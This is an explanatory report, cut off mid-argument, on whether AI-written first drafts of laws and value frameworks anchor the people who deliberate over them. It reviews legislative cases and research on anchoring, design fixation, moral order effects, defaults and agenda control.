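# Anchoring risks when AI systems draft the value frameworks humans deliberate over

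## How AI comes to draft value frameworks, and why that may matter

A value framework is a text that states what an institution or an AI system should value, or how it should decide. Examples include national constitutions and a hospital's policy on who gets a scarce treatment. In recent years, the companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have also written frameworks for the models themselves, usually called "constitutions". The legal-affairs site Lawfare explains that these documents aim to shape how an unpredictable system develops and how it trades one value off against another. The companies write them behind closed doors, and no outside party enforces them. One example is Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its model Claude, which *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes as a long explanation of why the model should behave in certain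 ways. In an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked members of the public to help write a constitution.

Language models now help write value frameworks. An AI draft is all or part of a framework that a language model wrote before the people responsible settled their own wording. Those people then debate the draft, amend it and vote. The concern is that they will end up closer to the draft than the information in it justifies, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Tom Martin, who runs a legal-AI company, calls this the "First Draft Trap" in *The AI Law Professor*, his column for the Thomson Reuters Institute. He argues that a lawyer who starts from a machine's draft has already accepted its framing, and that everything afterwards is editing. His column is about individual lawyers, and it states the worry clearly but doesn't test it. Few researchers have tested what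 happens when a group deliberates over an AI-drafted framework, and much of what follows therefore reasons from similar cases.

### The stages of drafting

Making a framework usually takes six stages. Someone chooses the question, offers examples of possible answers, writes a first draft, summarises the comments on it, revises the text and puts it up for adoption. Real processes skip or repeat stages, and AI can take part at any of them.

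Choosing which questions to deliberate over also means leaving others out. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI at this stage. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a system, described in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, that would connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, find gaps and inconsistencies, and regularly suggest updates. The government expects it to speed up law-making by as much as 70 percent. The system is still in development. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, hopes to release it to government bodies and legislators in 2027. If it works as planned, legislators will first encounter many questions on a list compiled by software.

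Organisers of a public consultation often begin with seed statements, which participants see before they add their own. A language model can produce dozens in seconds for the organiser to choose from. Martin recommends a similar step to lawyers as a cure for the First Draft Trap. Before requesting any draft, they should ask the model for three fundamentally different framings of the problem, each with its best argument and its worst weakness. This probably widens the view of someone who would otherwise have asked for a single draft. But it also lets the model influence the options one stage earlier, which may be why Martin tells lawyers to add possibilities of their own.

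ProPublica reported that in December 2025 a presenter told more than 100 staff at the US Department of Transportation that Google's Gemini model could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. The department's general counsel later said that getting a draft rule from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should go from idea to complete draft in 30 days. One employee concluded that the staff's job would be to proofread. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, objects that "[i]f you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking" (quoted in Ascher 2026, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*).

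Proofreading has already failed in one public case. In April 2026 South Africa published a draft national AI policy for comment. The notice, reproduced in UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), called the text "a point of departure". Within weeks the communications minister announced its withdrawal because journalists at News24 had found that several of the academic journals it cited did not exist. ITWeb (2026) records the formal withdrawal in June. According to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), the minister thought the most plausible explanation was that AI had generated the citations. This does not show that a model wrote the policy's substance. But the department missed invented journals, which are among the easiest faults to catch because anyone can look them up. An omitted policy option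 is harder to catch, since the draft contains nothing for a reviewer to look up.

A public draft can attract thousands of comments, and US agencies already use AI to sort them. If an AI summary omits an argument, the people revising the draft may never see it. Ascher doubts that an agency can easily check a summary of a large comment record without reading the comments itself, and suggests running models on past consultations and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, goes further by writing group statements based on participants' opinions.

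The Emirates' plan covers revision as well. At Davos in January 2026, Al Hammadi said the model would collect stakeholders' feedback on proposed laws and suggest improvements, according to Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate*. The same system would then find gaps in the law, propose text, gather objections and recommend responses. Any bias in the system could affect each of those steps.

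The same country has also given AI an advisory role at the adoption stage. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade* set out a plan to make a National Artificial Intelligence System an advisory member of the Cabinet and all federal boards from January 2026, to analyse their decisions in real time. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes that membership in the present tense.

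A white paper that the UAE Government (2026) launched at Davos describes AI as an assistant to legislators, with humans making the decision at every critical point. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* adds that the AI would draft within limits that humans set, and that humans would review its drafts. These rules give humans the final decision, but anchoring could still occur because the official making that decision would be reading a text that the AI had drafted.

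### AI drafts in legislatures

The use of AI for drafting is best documented publicly in law-making. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* points out that the United Arab Emirates was joining other countries that already used AI to write legislation.

The clearest case comes from Porto Alegre, Brazil. In 2023 the councillor Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for a municipal law to stop the water department from charging owners to replace stolen meters; Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* gives the wording. His prompt ran to 289 characters, and Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that ChatGPT returned eight articles and a rationale. Character limits had cut the text short. Rosário learned this only from the council's drafting office, and he went back to ChatGPT to fix it. The draft also included a proposal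 he had not asked for, that the owner would pay no water bill until the city replaced the meter. "I thought it was a good idea, and I kept it," he said. The Independent reported that his fellow councillors passed the text unanimously without knowing that a chatbot had written it. Rosário told them after the mayor had signed it.

That may have been anchoring, or the councillor may have recognised a good suggestion. We can't tell which, because nobody knows what the council would have passed from some other draft. Finding out would take an experiment in which comparable groups are randomly assigned different drafts, or none, to deliberate from. Rosário defended his use of ChatGPT by saying that councillors commonly copy the wording of a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT does the same thing in its own way. He has a point, because the realistic alternative to an AI draft is often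 another borrowed draft. Anyone claiming harm therefore has to specify the alternative they are comparing the AI draft with.

American legislators have tried similar experiments. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, said in 2023 that ChatGPT supplied 70 percent of what he needed for a bill on generative AI. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) lists others: New York assemblymember Clyde Vanel and congressman Ro Khanna in 2023, and Arizona representative Alexander Kolodin, who used ChatGPT in 2024 for part of a bill on political deepfakes.

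The first draft matters more in citizens' ballot initiatives, because voters can generally only accept or reject the text, not amend it. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that AI will make initiatives cheaper and more frequent by automating the drafting and the campaign, and that deliberation will suffer. His main illustration, which he acknowledges is fictional, is a European vote in 2029 in which an AI system drafts a mass-deportation law and steers it to victory. The scenario shows how such a campaign could work but is not evidence that one has taken place.

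The Californian assemblymember Maggy Krell planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would invalidate any law in whose making AI had replaced human decision-making. It needs two-thirds of both houses and then the voters' approval. It would not ban AI drafting altogether, and lawmakers could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws. Krell did not explain how anyone would determine that a machine had replaced human judgment, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a rule needs to be precise about what it forbids. This is difficult in ordinary cases, because a legislator who reads an AI draft, changes a tenth of it and votes yes has formally made a decision, but may still have reached a result that no other starting text would have produced. NPR also points out that lobbyists often write bills that lawmakers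 adopt nearly whole. Cary Coglianese, of the University of Pennsylvania, thinks AI could reduce human error and prejudice in law-making, though he fears that legislators who rely on it too much will stop thinking problems through.

### Narrowing and slant

A draft could distort a group's work in two ways, either of which can occur without the other. Narrowing reduces the range of options or reasons the group considers, and slant shifts the group's result in one direction.

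In a hypothetical example, a panel of ten people writes a rule on when an AI may refuse a request. Each member starts with a position from 0 (refuse only what the law forbids) to 10 (refuse at the slightest doubt), and the panel adopts the average.

| What the panel saw first | Opening positions | Result | Range considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 | 1 to 9 |
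| A draft that narrows | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | 4 to 6 |
| A draft that slants | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6 | 2 to 10 |
| A draft that does both | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | 6 to 8 |

A researcher who compared only the results would see no problem with the draft that narrows the range of positions, because the panel settles on 5 with or without it. But with that draft, nobody argued for 1 or 9, so the compromise was never tested against its strongest critics. A draft can also narrow the reasons members consider without changing their positions. Without a draft, members might raise harm to third parties, the user's right to information, and the needs of someone who has nobody else to ask. If the draft discusses only harm, they may keep their ten positions but argue only about harm.

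Narrowing concerns the range of positions panel members consider before they reach agreement, not the agreement itself. A panel that hears out everyone from 1 to 9 and then converges on 5 has done what panels are meant to do.

### The worry as an argument

Four premises carry the worry.

1. AI drafts lean in particular directions and resemble one another.
2. A draft seen first changes what people write and think.
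3. Group deliberation does not undo the change.
4. The change is not the learning that deliberation exists to produce.

If all four premises hold, people who deliberate over an AI draft will tend to reach a narrower or more slanted framework than they would have without it, and they will be worse off for it. Later sections cover the evidence for each premise. Before turning to that evidence, we can work out how much of the worry would remain if one premise were false.

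Premise 1 has two parts, that AI drafts lean and that they resemble one another, and either could be false while the other is true. If the drafts lean, but each in its own direction, any single panel could still reach the wrong conclusion, but the errors would roughly cancel across a hundred panels, much as they might with a hundred human drafters. If the drafts instead resemble one another but sit in the middle of the range, slant is no longer a concern. Narrowing would still occur on a large scale, because a hundred institutions would be starting from nearly the same draft.

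If premise 2 is false, a draft's slant affects only the text, and the panel edits it out like any other fault. If the premise is only partly true, people might keep a draft's wording to save effort without changing their own opinions. The text would then misstate what they believe, but asking them privately would reveal the mismatch. If the draft has changed their opinions as well, asking them again would not reveal a mismatch, and they would be poor reviewers of the text.

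If one of the premises is false, premise 3 would be the most convenient. Members would start out influenced by the draft but overcome that influence by arguing, so the remedy would be to protect the time for argument. But a process that promises a finished draft in 30 days, or laws 70 percent faster, might leave too little time for that.

Premise 4 differs from the other three because measurement alone cannot establish it. Suppose the panel on refusals moves from 5 to 6 because the draft described a danger that none of the ten had thought of. The draft changed their minds and discussion did not change them back, but nothing went wrong, because they had learned something. Rosário would say the same of the water bills. Someone who calls such a shift a distortion has to show that the members moved further than the draft's reasons warranted, or that they would have rejected those reasons if they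 had seen the alternatives first.

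## What anchoring is, and whether it applies to texts and values

Most of the evidence for premise 2, that seeing a draft first changes what people write and think, comes from experiments in which people estimate numbers. Because a constitution is a text about values, we need to know both how strong and reliable anchoring is in those experiments and how much of it carries over to texts and moral judgments.

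### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration of anchoring. The experimenters spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants, having rigged it to stop at 10 or 65 (Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*). Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

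Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, developed a way to measure how strong such an effect is. Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, give the formula for their anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this comes to (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. The index would be 0 if the wheel had no influence and 1 if the answers differed as much as the anchors did. Jacowitz and Kahneman found a mean of 0.49 across their own questions.

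The index doesn't show where people would have ended up without an anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman therefore asked a separate group for unprompted estimates, and set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. Studies of drafts likewise need a group that works without one. Suppose the hypothetical panels writing a rule on refusals, scored from 0 to 10, settle on 4 when they start from a draft at 3, and on 6 when they start from a draft at 8. The index is (6 − 4) ÷ (8 − 3) = 0.4, wherever panels with no draft settle. If those panels settle on 4, the low draft made no difference and the high draft moved its panels halfway from 4 to 8. If they settle on 5, each draft moved its panels by one point.

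The index also misses narrowing, because it compares only medians, and it counts all movement towards the anchor, justified or not. Counting all movement didn't matter with the wheel, because a random number carries no information about the United Nations, so any movement towards it was a mistake. But a draft usually contains information and arguments, so part of the movement it causes may be learning.

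### Why anchors work, and what each explanation predicts for a draft

Psychologists have four main explanations of anchoring, and these make different predictions about someone who reads a draft.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of this idea, in which a person checks whether the current value seems plausible, shifts it if it doesn't, and repeats this until a value passes. Usually a range of values is plausible, so people stop near the end of the range closer to where they started. A panel member who worked this way would edit a clause only until it was acceptable, even if they would have preferred a wording further from the original. If this explanation is right, the anchor's effect should weaken as people get more time.

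Röseler and colleagues tested the prediction about time in four preregistered experiments with 898 participants and found no effect of time in any of them. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint of either half or twice the true length, and their estimates were on average 1,567 km longer after the high hints. Participants who had two minutes for the whole task were not significantly more anchored than those with no limit, but they also reported feeling no more rushed, which weakens the test. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, did find stronger anchoring in people under extra mental load, and its overall results fitted the adjustment explanation fairly well. Distraction probably makes anchoring worse, but organisers can't count on a longer meeting to remove it.

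Another explanation is selective recall. The anchor prompts people to look for reasons why it might be right, and those reasons are still on their minds when they give their own answer. If so, an anchor should work mainly on the question it concerns. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) cites an experiment by Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler in which a number for the height of the Brandenburg Gate influenced estimates of its height much more than estimates of its width. This explanation would be the most worrying for a panel, because members would think of reasons for the clauses in the draft, fail to think of what it left out, and sincerely believe in the result. But selective recall has also done badly in recent tests. Röseler and colleagues consider it falsified, and the metastudy's results fit adjustment better. A draft may still narrow the reasons people consider in some other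 way, but research on numbers now gives that idea little support.

An anchor might also change how people use the answer scale without changing what they believe. After someone has been thinking about small weights, 500 kg sounds like a lot, so they may give a lower figure for a giraffe while picturing the same giraffe. A very strict draft could likewise make a moderate rule look lenient. Panel members would then rate the rule differently but still decide actual requests the same way, and organisers could check this by asking them to rule on concrete cases. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Anchors still affect estimates after a dozen intervening questions on the same scale, by which time a momentary distortion should have worn off. But in two of the experiments by Röseler and colleagues, participants answered without typing a number, as panel members usually do. They used a visual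 scale or chose between two options, and anchoring mostly disappeared.

Finally, people may treat the anchor as a hint about the true value. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* describes a version in which they do this without much thought. If people treat a draft this way, its influence should depend on how much they trust whoever or whatever wrote it, and should disappear once they know the content is arbitrary. Consistent with this, the metastudy found weaker effects for anchors that were less informative about the answer. But hints can't explain every case, because people were also influenced by a number they had just seen a wheel land on. Collins argues that following a credible hint isn't a bias, which matters for whether a draft's influence is legitimate.

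More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. A panel member could treat the draft as a hint when editing one clause and stop editing too soon on the next.

### How well numerical anchoring has held up

Anchoring held up when other laboratories repeated the experiments, unlike some well-known findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Every question produced a significant effect in every sample. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, which is very large by the field's standards.

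*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 results and found an average effect of about 0.83 standard deviations, which remained large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was random, when it concerned a different kind of quantity, or when people happened to see it but didn't compare it with the answer. The wheel of fortune, the most famous anchor, is random and so belongs to a fairly weak type. A draft value framework is relevant to the question, and its readers have to compare it with their own views, so in these respects it resembles the stronger anchors.

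Yasseri and Reher tested relevant anchors outside the laboratory, on 549 players of a forecasting game who didn't know they were in an experiment. One question asked how long a flight from Toronto to Paris would take. Everyone saw the previous Thursday's time, 6 hours 36 minutes. Players who unlocked a second hint saw, at random, either the longest recent flight (6:51) or the shortest (6:23). Across all questions, the mean anchoring index was 0.61. Experienced players and players with a good record were about as susceptible as the rest.

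This experiment also measured whether hints narrowed the range of answers. When the second hint was close to what players would otherwise have guessed, their answers clustered more tightly than those of players who hadn't seen it. Distant hints spread the answers out, because some players followed them and others didn't. When the researchers replaced the factual hint with a made-up prediction from "Sally", supposedly a member of the game's staff, answers moved further toward the hint and were more alike. If drafts work in the same way, a reasonable-looking one would reduce the variety of views on a panel more than an extreme one. But players chose whether to unlock the second hint, so those who saw it may have differed from those who didn't. The factual hints were also true, and people with better information should agree more.

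Anchoring seems to be weaker when people make choices than when they estimate quantities. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found that irrelevant numbers had a large effect on doctors' estimates of risk, but the treatments the doctors chose did not differ. Adopting a clause is a choice, so a draft might change how dangerous panel members think a type of request is without changing the rule they vote for.

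The most direct challenge to premise 2 comes from research on academic peer review. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen et al., 2023), 108 researchers were asked to score a fake computer science paper. One group saw the paper with its main results in an animated graph. The other group first scored it from a frozen frame of the graph, which made the results look much weaker. The experimenters then blamed a technical error, showed this group the full animation and let them revise their scores. If these reviewers had anchored on their first impression, their revised scores would have stayed below those of the group that saw the correct paper from the start.

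The experts did not stay anchored to their first scores. Liu and colleagues report the probability that a randomly chosen score from the group with the correct paper is higher than one from the other group, where 0.50 means no difference. After the correction, this fell from 0.64 to 0.49 for the quality of the evaluation and from 0.59 to 0.50 for the overall score. So experts who judge a document can fully revise their view of it. With only 108 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the estimates don't suggest one.

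A panel revising a constitution is in a harder position than these reviewers were. The reviewers learned exactly what had been wrong through an objective correction they could not miss, but nobody tells a panel when the draft omits an important consideration. The reviewers were also returning to their own scores, not to a text somebody else had written.

Organisers can't avoid the problem by choosing panel members who resist anchors, because researchers can't reliably tell who those people are. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, by Röseler, Weber and colleagues, analysed more than 50,000 estimates and concluded that existing measures of individual susceptibility are unreliable. Researchers can still measure anchoring by comparing groups.

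### Designers who copy a flawed example

Research on design fixation is closer to drafting, because participants produce something with many parts after seeing an example. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked designers to work individually on ideas for a bicycle rack for cars, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. They also gave some of the designers a picture of an existing solution, deliberately including features that broke the rules of the task. According to *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, for example, the coffee-cup brief forbade straws and mouthpieces.

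Linsey, Tseng and colleagues summarise the outcome in *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception* (2010). Designers who saw an example could end up with a smaller range of solutions, and they carried features of the example into their own designs, even features that violated the brief. In this report's terms, the examples caused narrowing and also spread errors that the designers had good reason to reject. Jansson and Smith's participants repeated flawed features even when told to avoid them, though such instructions did help in some later experiments.

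At a 2008 workshop for about 50 educators and researchers in engineering design, Linsey and colleagues asked participants for as many ideas as possible for a machine to shell peanuts without electricity, and offered a prize for the greatest number. One group saw only the problem. Another also saw a poor example solution, and a third saw the same example along with material meant to counteract it. The academics showed statistically significant fixation, and they only partly noticed it. Asking panel members whether a draft influenced them therefore wouldn't settle whether it did.

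Fixation varies with the people and the example. Linsey and colleagues cite work by Terry Purcell and John Gero suggesting that designers are more likely to fixate when an example uses principles familiar from their own discipline. By analogy, lawyers might fixate more than other panel members on a draft in conventional legal language, though nobody in these studies tested that. Teams can fixate too. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (2013), Howard, Maier and colleagues gave Jansson and Smith's problems to 12 teams of master's students. Teams that had learned about fixation repeated fewer features of the examples than teams that hadn't (p = 0.025).

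The designers had to produce new ideas, so copying counted as failure, whereas a panel may be right to keep most of a good draft. The designers also faced practical constraints, while a panel has to settle conflicts between values, and its members can disagree about what counts as a flaw. The method would still transfer well. An experimenter could insert into a draft a clause that contradicts the panel's own instructions, then count how many panels adopt it. Panels could learn nothing useful from the clause, so adopting it would show a failure of review. The invented journals in South Africa's draft policy were an accidental version of this test.

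### Order effects in moral judgment

A value framework depends on moral judgments, which can change with the order in which people consider cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophical training prevents this by giving moral dilemmas in varying orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside academia. In one pair of dilemmas, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley, in one case by switching it to a track where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing someone in front of it. People who considered the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two actions alike.

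The order effects were about as large among the philosophers as in the other groups. Order also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm can be permissible as a side effect even when the same harm would be wrong as a means. This is relevant to writing a constitution, because its authors also have to move between particular cases and general principles.

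In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case or other ways to describe it, but this did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, or were experts on it, were no less affected.

In one respect, these experiments fit the definition of anchoring better than most experiments with drafts could, because everyone saw the same cases and so neither order gave people information that the others lacked. But the experiments were very different from a panel's deliberation. Participants answered alone, without debate, about imaginary dilemmas, and they were probably trying to be consistent with their own earlier answers, not following a text. The results make it plausible that the order of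 clauses or examples in a draft affects which principles its readers accept, but they don't show that readers move towards the draft's own position.

Besides testing anchoring with numbers, Klein and colleagues repeated an old survey experiment about whether the United States should admit reporters from a hostile country, in this case North Korea. People were more willing to admit them if they had first answered whether North Korea should admit American reporters. The difference was 0.30 standard deviations, and it was statistically significant in only about a third of the 36 samples. Question order did affect a judgment about fairness, but the effect was a quarter of the size of the weakest numerical anchoring effect in the same study, which is a reason not to assume that values shift as easily as numerical estimates.

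Wording, however, had a very large effect. In another experiment that Klein and colleagues repeated, 62 percent of the original respondents said that the United States should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46 percent said that it should forbid them, although the two answers mean the same thing in practice. In the repeat, the difference was 1.96 standard deviations, and the effect was significant in all but one sample. Whoever drafts a clause chooses between such wordings, and a panel that sees only one may not realise that it would have answered the other differently. As with the reporters, though, respondents answered quickly and individually, with no chance for discussion.

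### Measuring the pull of a text

This research gives good reason to expect that people will keep more of a plausible draft than they would have written themselves, and that expertise won't reliably prevent this. We can't work out how much more from the numerical results, because changes to a text can't be measured on a single scale, as the distance between an estimate and an anchor can. A panel can accept one clause, reverse another, weaken a third and add something new.

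One solution is to apply the anchoring index to clauses. Suppose researchers write two drafts, and draft A contains ten clauses that draft B lacks. They randomly assign comparable panels to one draft or the other. Panels that start from A adopt seven of the ten clauses on average, and panels that start from B write three of them on their own. The drafts differ by ten clauses and the results by four, so the index is (7 − 3) ÷ (10 − 0) = 0.4. Counting only how many of A's clauses survived would give 0.7, which overstates the draft's influence because it includes three clauses that panels write anyway.

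Even this index weights all clauses equally, although changing "must" to "should" in one clause may matter more than deleting five others. It also doesn't show why a clause survived. The members may have found the clause persuasive, or they may have kept it because it would take effect unless someone objected, which would be a default effect.

A draft can also influence a panel through what it omits, not only through the clauses that survive. If neither A nor B mentions people who have nobody else to ask for help, comparing the two can't reveal that the omission mattered. To detect this, researchers need panels that start with no draft. They can list every topic those panels raise, then check which never come up when a panel starts from A or B.

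They would also need to record the reasons members give, along with the clauses they adopt. If two panels passed the same rule on refusals but for different reasons, they would probably disagree about how to apply it to the first hard case.

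## Defaults, control of the proposal and the advantage of speaking first

A panel can adopt most of an AI draft even if the draft has anchored nobody. Members may leave a clause in because removing it takes a motion and a vote. They may pass a rule most dislike if the only alternative is worse. Or the draft's position may spread through the discussion because everyone read it before anyone spoke. Researchers study these effects separately, as defaults, agenda control and order of speech.

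These differences affect which remedies will work. A fairer voting procedure won't undo anchoring, but it may be enough if a bad procedure slanted the text without changing members' opinions.

### Clauses that stay unless someone removes them

A default is the option that takes effect if nobody acts. In organ donation, the usual example, some countries ask people to sign up as donors, while others register everyone who doesn't refuse. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found that registration in European countries was nearly 60 percentage points higher where it was automatic (recounted in Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021, *The effectiveness of nudging*). But countries differ in many other ways, so experiments are better evidence.

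A draft's clauses become defaults when the panel keeps each one unless somebody proposes a change. Many drafting processes work this way though nobody chose it. The chair goes through the text, asks for objections, hears none and moves on.

Psychologists offer three explanations for why people stick with defaults, the simplest of which is effort. Ticking a box is easy, but a panel member who wants to replace a clause has to write a new one, explain it and win over colleagues.

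People also read a default as a recommendation, and they may infer that the organisers circulated the text because they think it is sensible. Some members may discount a clause because a machine wrote it, but others may assume that the organisers checked it and stand behind it.

The remaining explanation is that people tend to judge options as gains or losses compared with what they already have, and give more weight to losses. Suppose a draft promises a fuller answer to users who have nobody else to ask. Deleting the promise feels like taking something away from those users. If the draft had never included it, leaving it out would not have felt like a loss, even though the final text would be the same.

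*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no choice. If that average carried over to panels, a clause that 40 percent of them would vote to add to a draft would be kept by 67 percent if it were already there and they had to vote to remove it.

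But the effect varied a lot around this average. It was positive and statistically significant in 46 of the 58 cases, not significant in ten, and significantly negative in two. To find out why, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each of the three mechanisms. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or like the existing state of affairs. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. Real institutions sometimes do, as when Chile replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. So this isn't good evidence that effort is unimportant to a panel, where amending a clause takes far more work than ticking a box.

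Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which merely calling a policy the "status quo" made it more attractive. An organiser who calls an AI draft "the current text" may therefore give it an advantage that calling it "one possible text" would not. South Africa's notice called its draft AI policy "a point of departure", which falls somewhere between those two labels.

Defaults affected consumer choices more than environmental ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that this is because people hold environmental preferences more firmly. The 2026 review *Emotion Beyond Bias* similarly reports that the effect of such interventions depends on whether people already wanted the option. Members with settled convictions about, say, assisted dying would then be hard to move with a default. The risk would be greater for the many framework clauses on which nobody arrived with a view.

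Time pressure also seems to strengthen defaults. In four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that defaults had a bigger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer. Röseler's group, by contrast, found no effect of time on numerical anchors. A longer schedule might therefore remove a draft's advantage as a default but not its effect as an anchor, while an agency that wants a finished rule in 30 days would be subject to both effects.

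### The dispute over publication bias

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a technique that steers people's choices without removing any options. Researchers now dispute whether nudges work at all, and a draft's power as a default depends partly on who is right.

Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which they later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults was higher, at 0.62. But the smaller studies reported larger effects, a pattern that appears when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. If this publication bias was severe, adjusting for it would reduce the average for all nudges to 0.08. Mertens and colleagues thought the data only partly supported the assumption of severe bias.

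*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data. It combined many statistical models of how publication bias might work instead of assuming a level of bias, and gave more weight to the models that predicted the data best. The average effect fell to 0.04.

That headline result is weaker evidence about defaults than it seems, because Maier and colleagues did not estimate the effect of defaults separately. They grouped defaults with other "structure" interventions, which change how options are arranged, and found a corrected effect of 0.12 for the category, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The evidence for and against an effect in this category was almost evenly balanced. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three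 to one. They also accepted that some nudges might work even where the average effect is zero.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also criticized the original analysis in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. They applied three corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. Yet they named defaults as one of the few techniques they would expect to have large and consistent effects, citing Jachimowicz and colleagues.

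Another objection is that averaging such varied studies is meaningless. Joe, Leif and Uri (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, point out that the largest effect in the data came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more of it. Averaging this with text messages about bedtime gives a number that describes neither. They also suggest that publication bias could run the other way for defaults, because researchers may not bother to test an effect that everyone already accepts. Jachimowicz and colleagues' own check did suggest that the missing studies had larger effects, although such checks are unreliable when results vary as widely as these do.

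Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traced the near-zero averages to an assumption that true effects spread symmetrically around their mean. Of the published estimates, 91 percent were positive. A symmetrical model centred near zero can fit this only if many nudges backfired and went unpublished. That may have happened, but the data would also fit if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. Replication Index estimated that 72 percent of the statistically significant positive results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

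It seems safe to conclude that defaults can have a real effect, but not that the effect will be 27 percentage points in any particular case. A larger uncertainty is how well these findings apply to a drafting panel, since nearly all of this research concerns individuals making one choice about their own money, food or medical care. On a panel, one determined member can object on behalf of everyone, which should weaken defaults, but that member has to object in public and take up other people's time.

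A fairly simple experiment could distinguish a default effect from anchoring. Organisers would give every panel the same draft. For each clause, half the panels would keep it unless a majority removed it, and half would drop it unless a majority voted it in. Since all the panels would have read the same words, any difference in the final texts would come from the voting rule.

### Who decides what goes to a vote

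*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes how someone who controls a proposal can prevail over the majority without changing anyone's opinion. In many American school districts, a superintendent or board proposed a budget and residents voted yes or no. Nobody else could make a proposal, so voters had to choose between that budget and whatever the law prescribed if it failed. The standard theory of the time had predicted a budget close to the one the median voter wanted, on the assumption that a rival could always propose that budget and win.

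The same logic applies to a value framework. Suppose a panel is writing a rule on how cautious an AI model should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. The median member wants 50, the existing rule is 20, and the drafter wants 90. Each member votes for the existing rule or the drafter's proposal, whichever is closer to their own view, and for the proposal if the two are equally close.

The existing rule is 30 points away from what the median member wants. That member will therefore accept any proposal no more than 30 points away on the other side:

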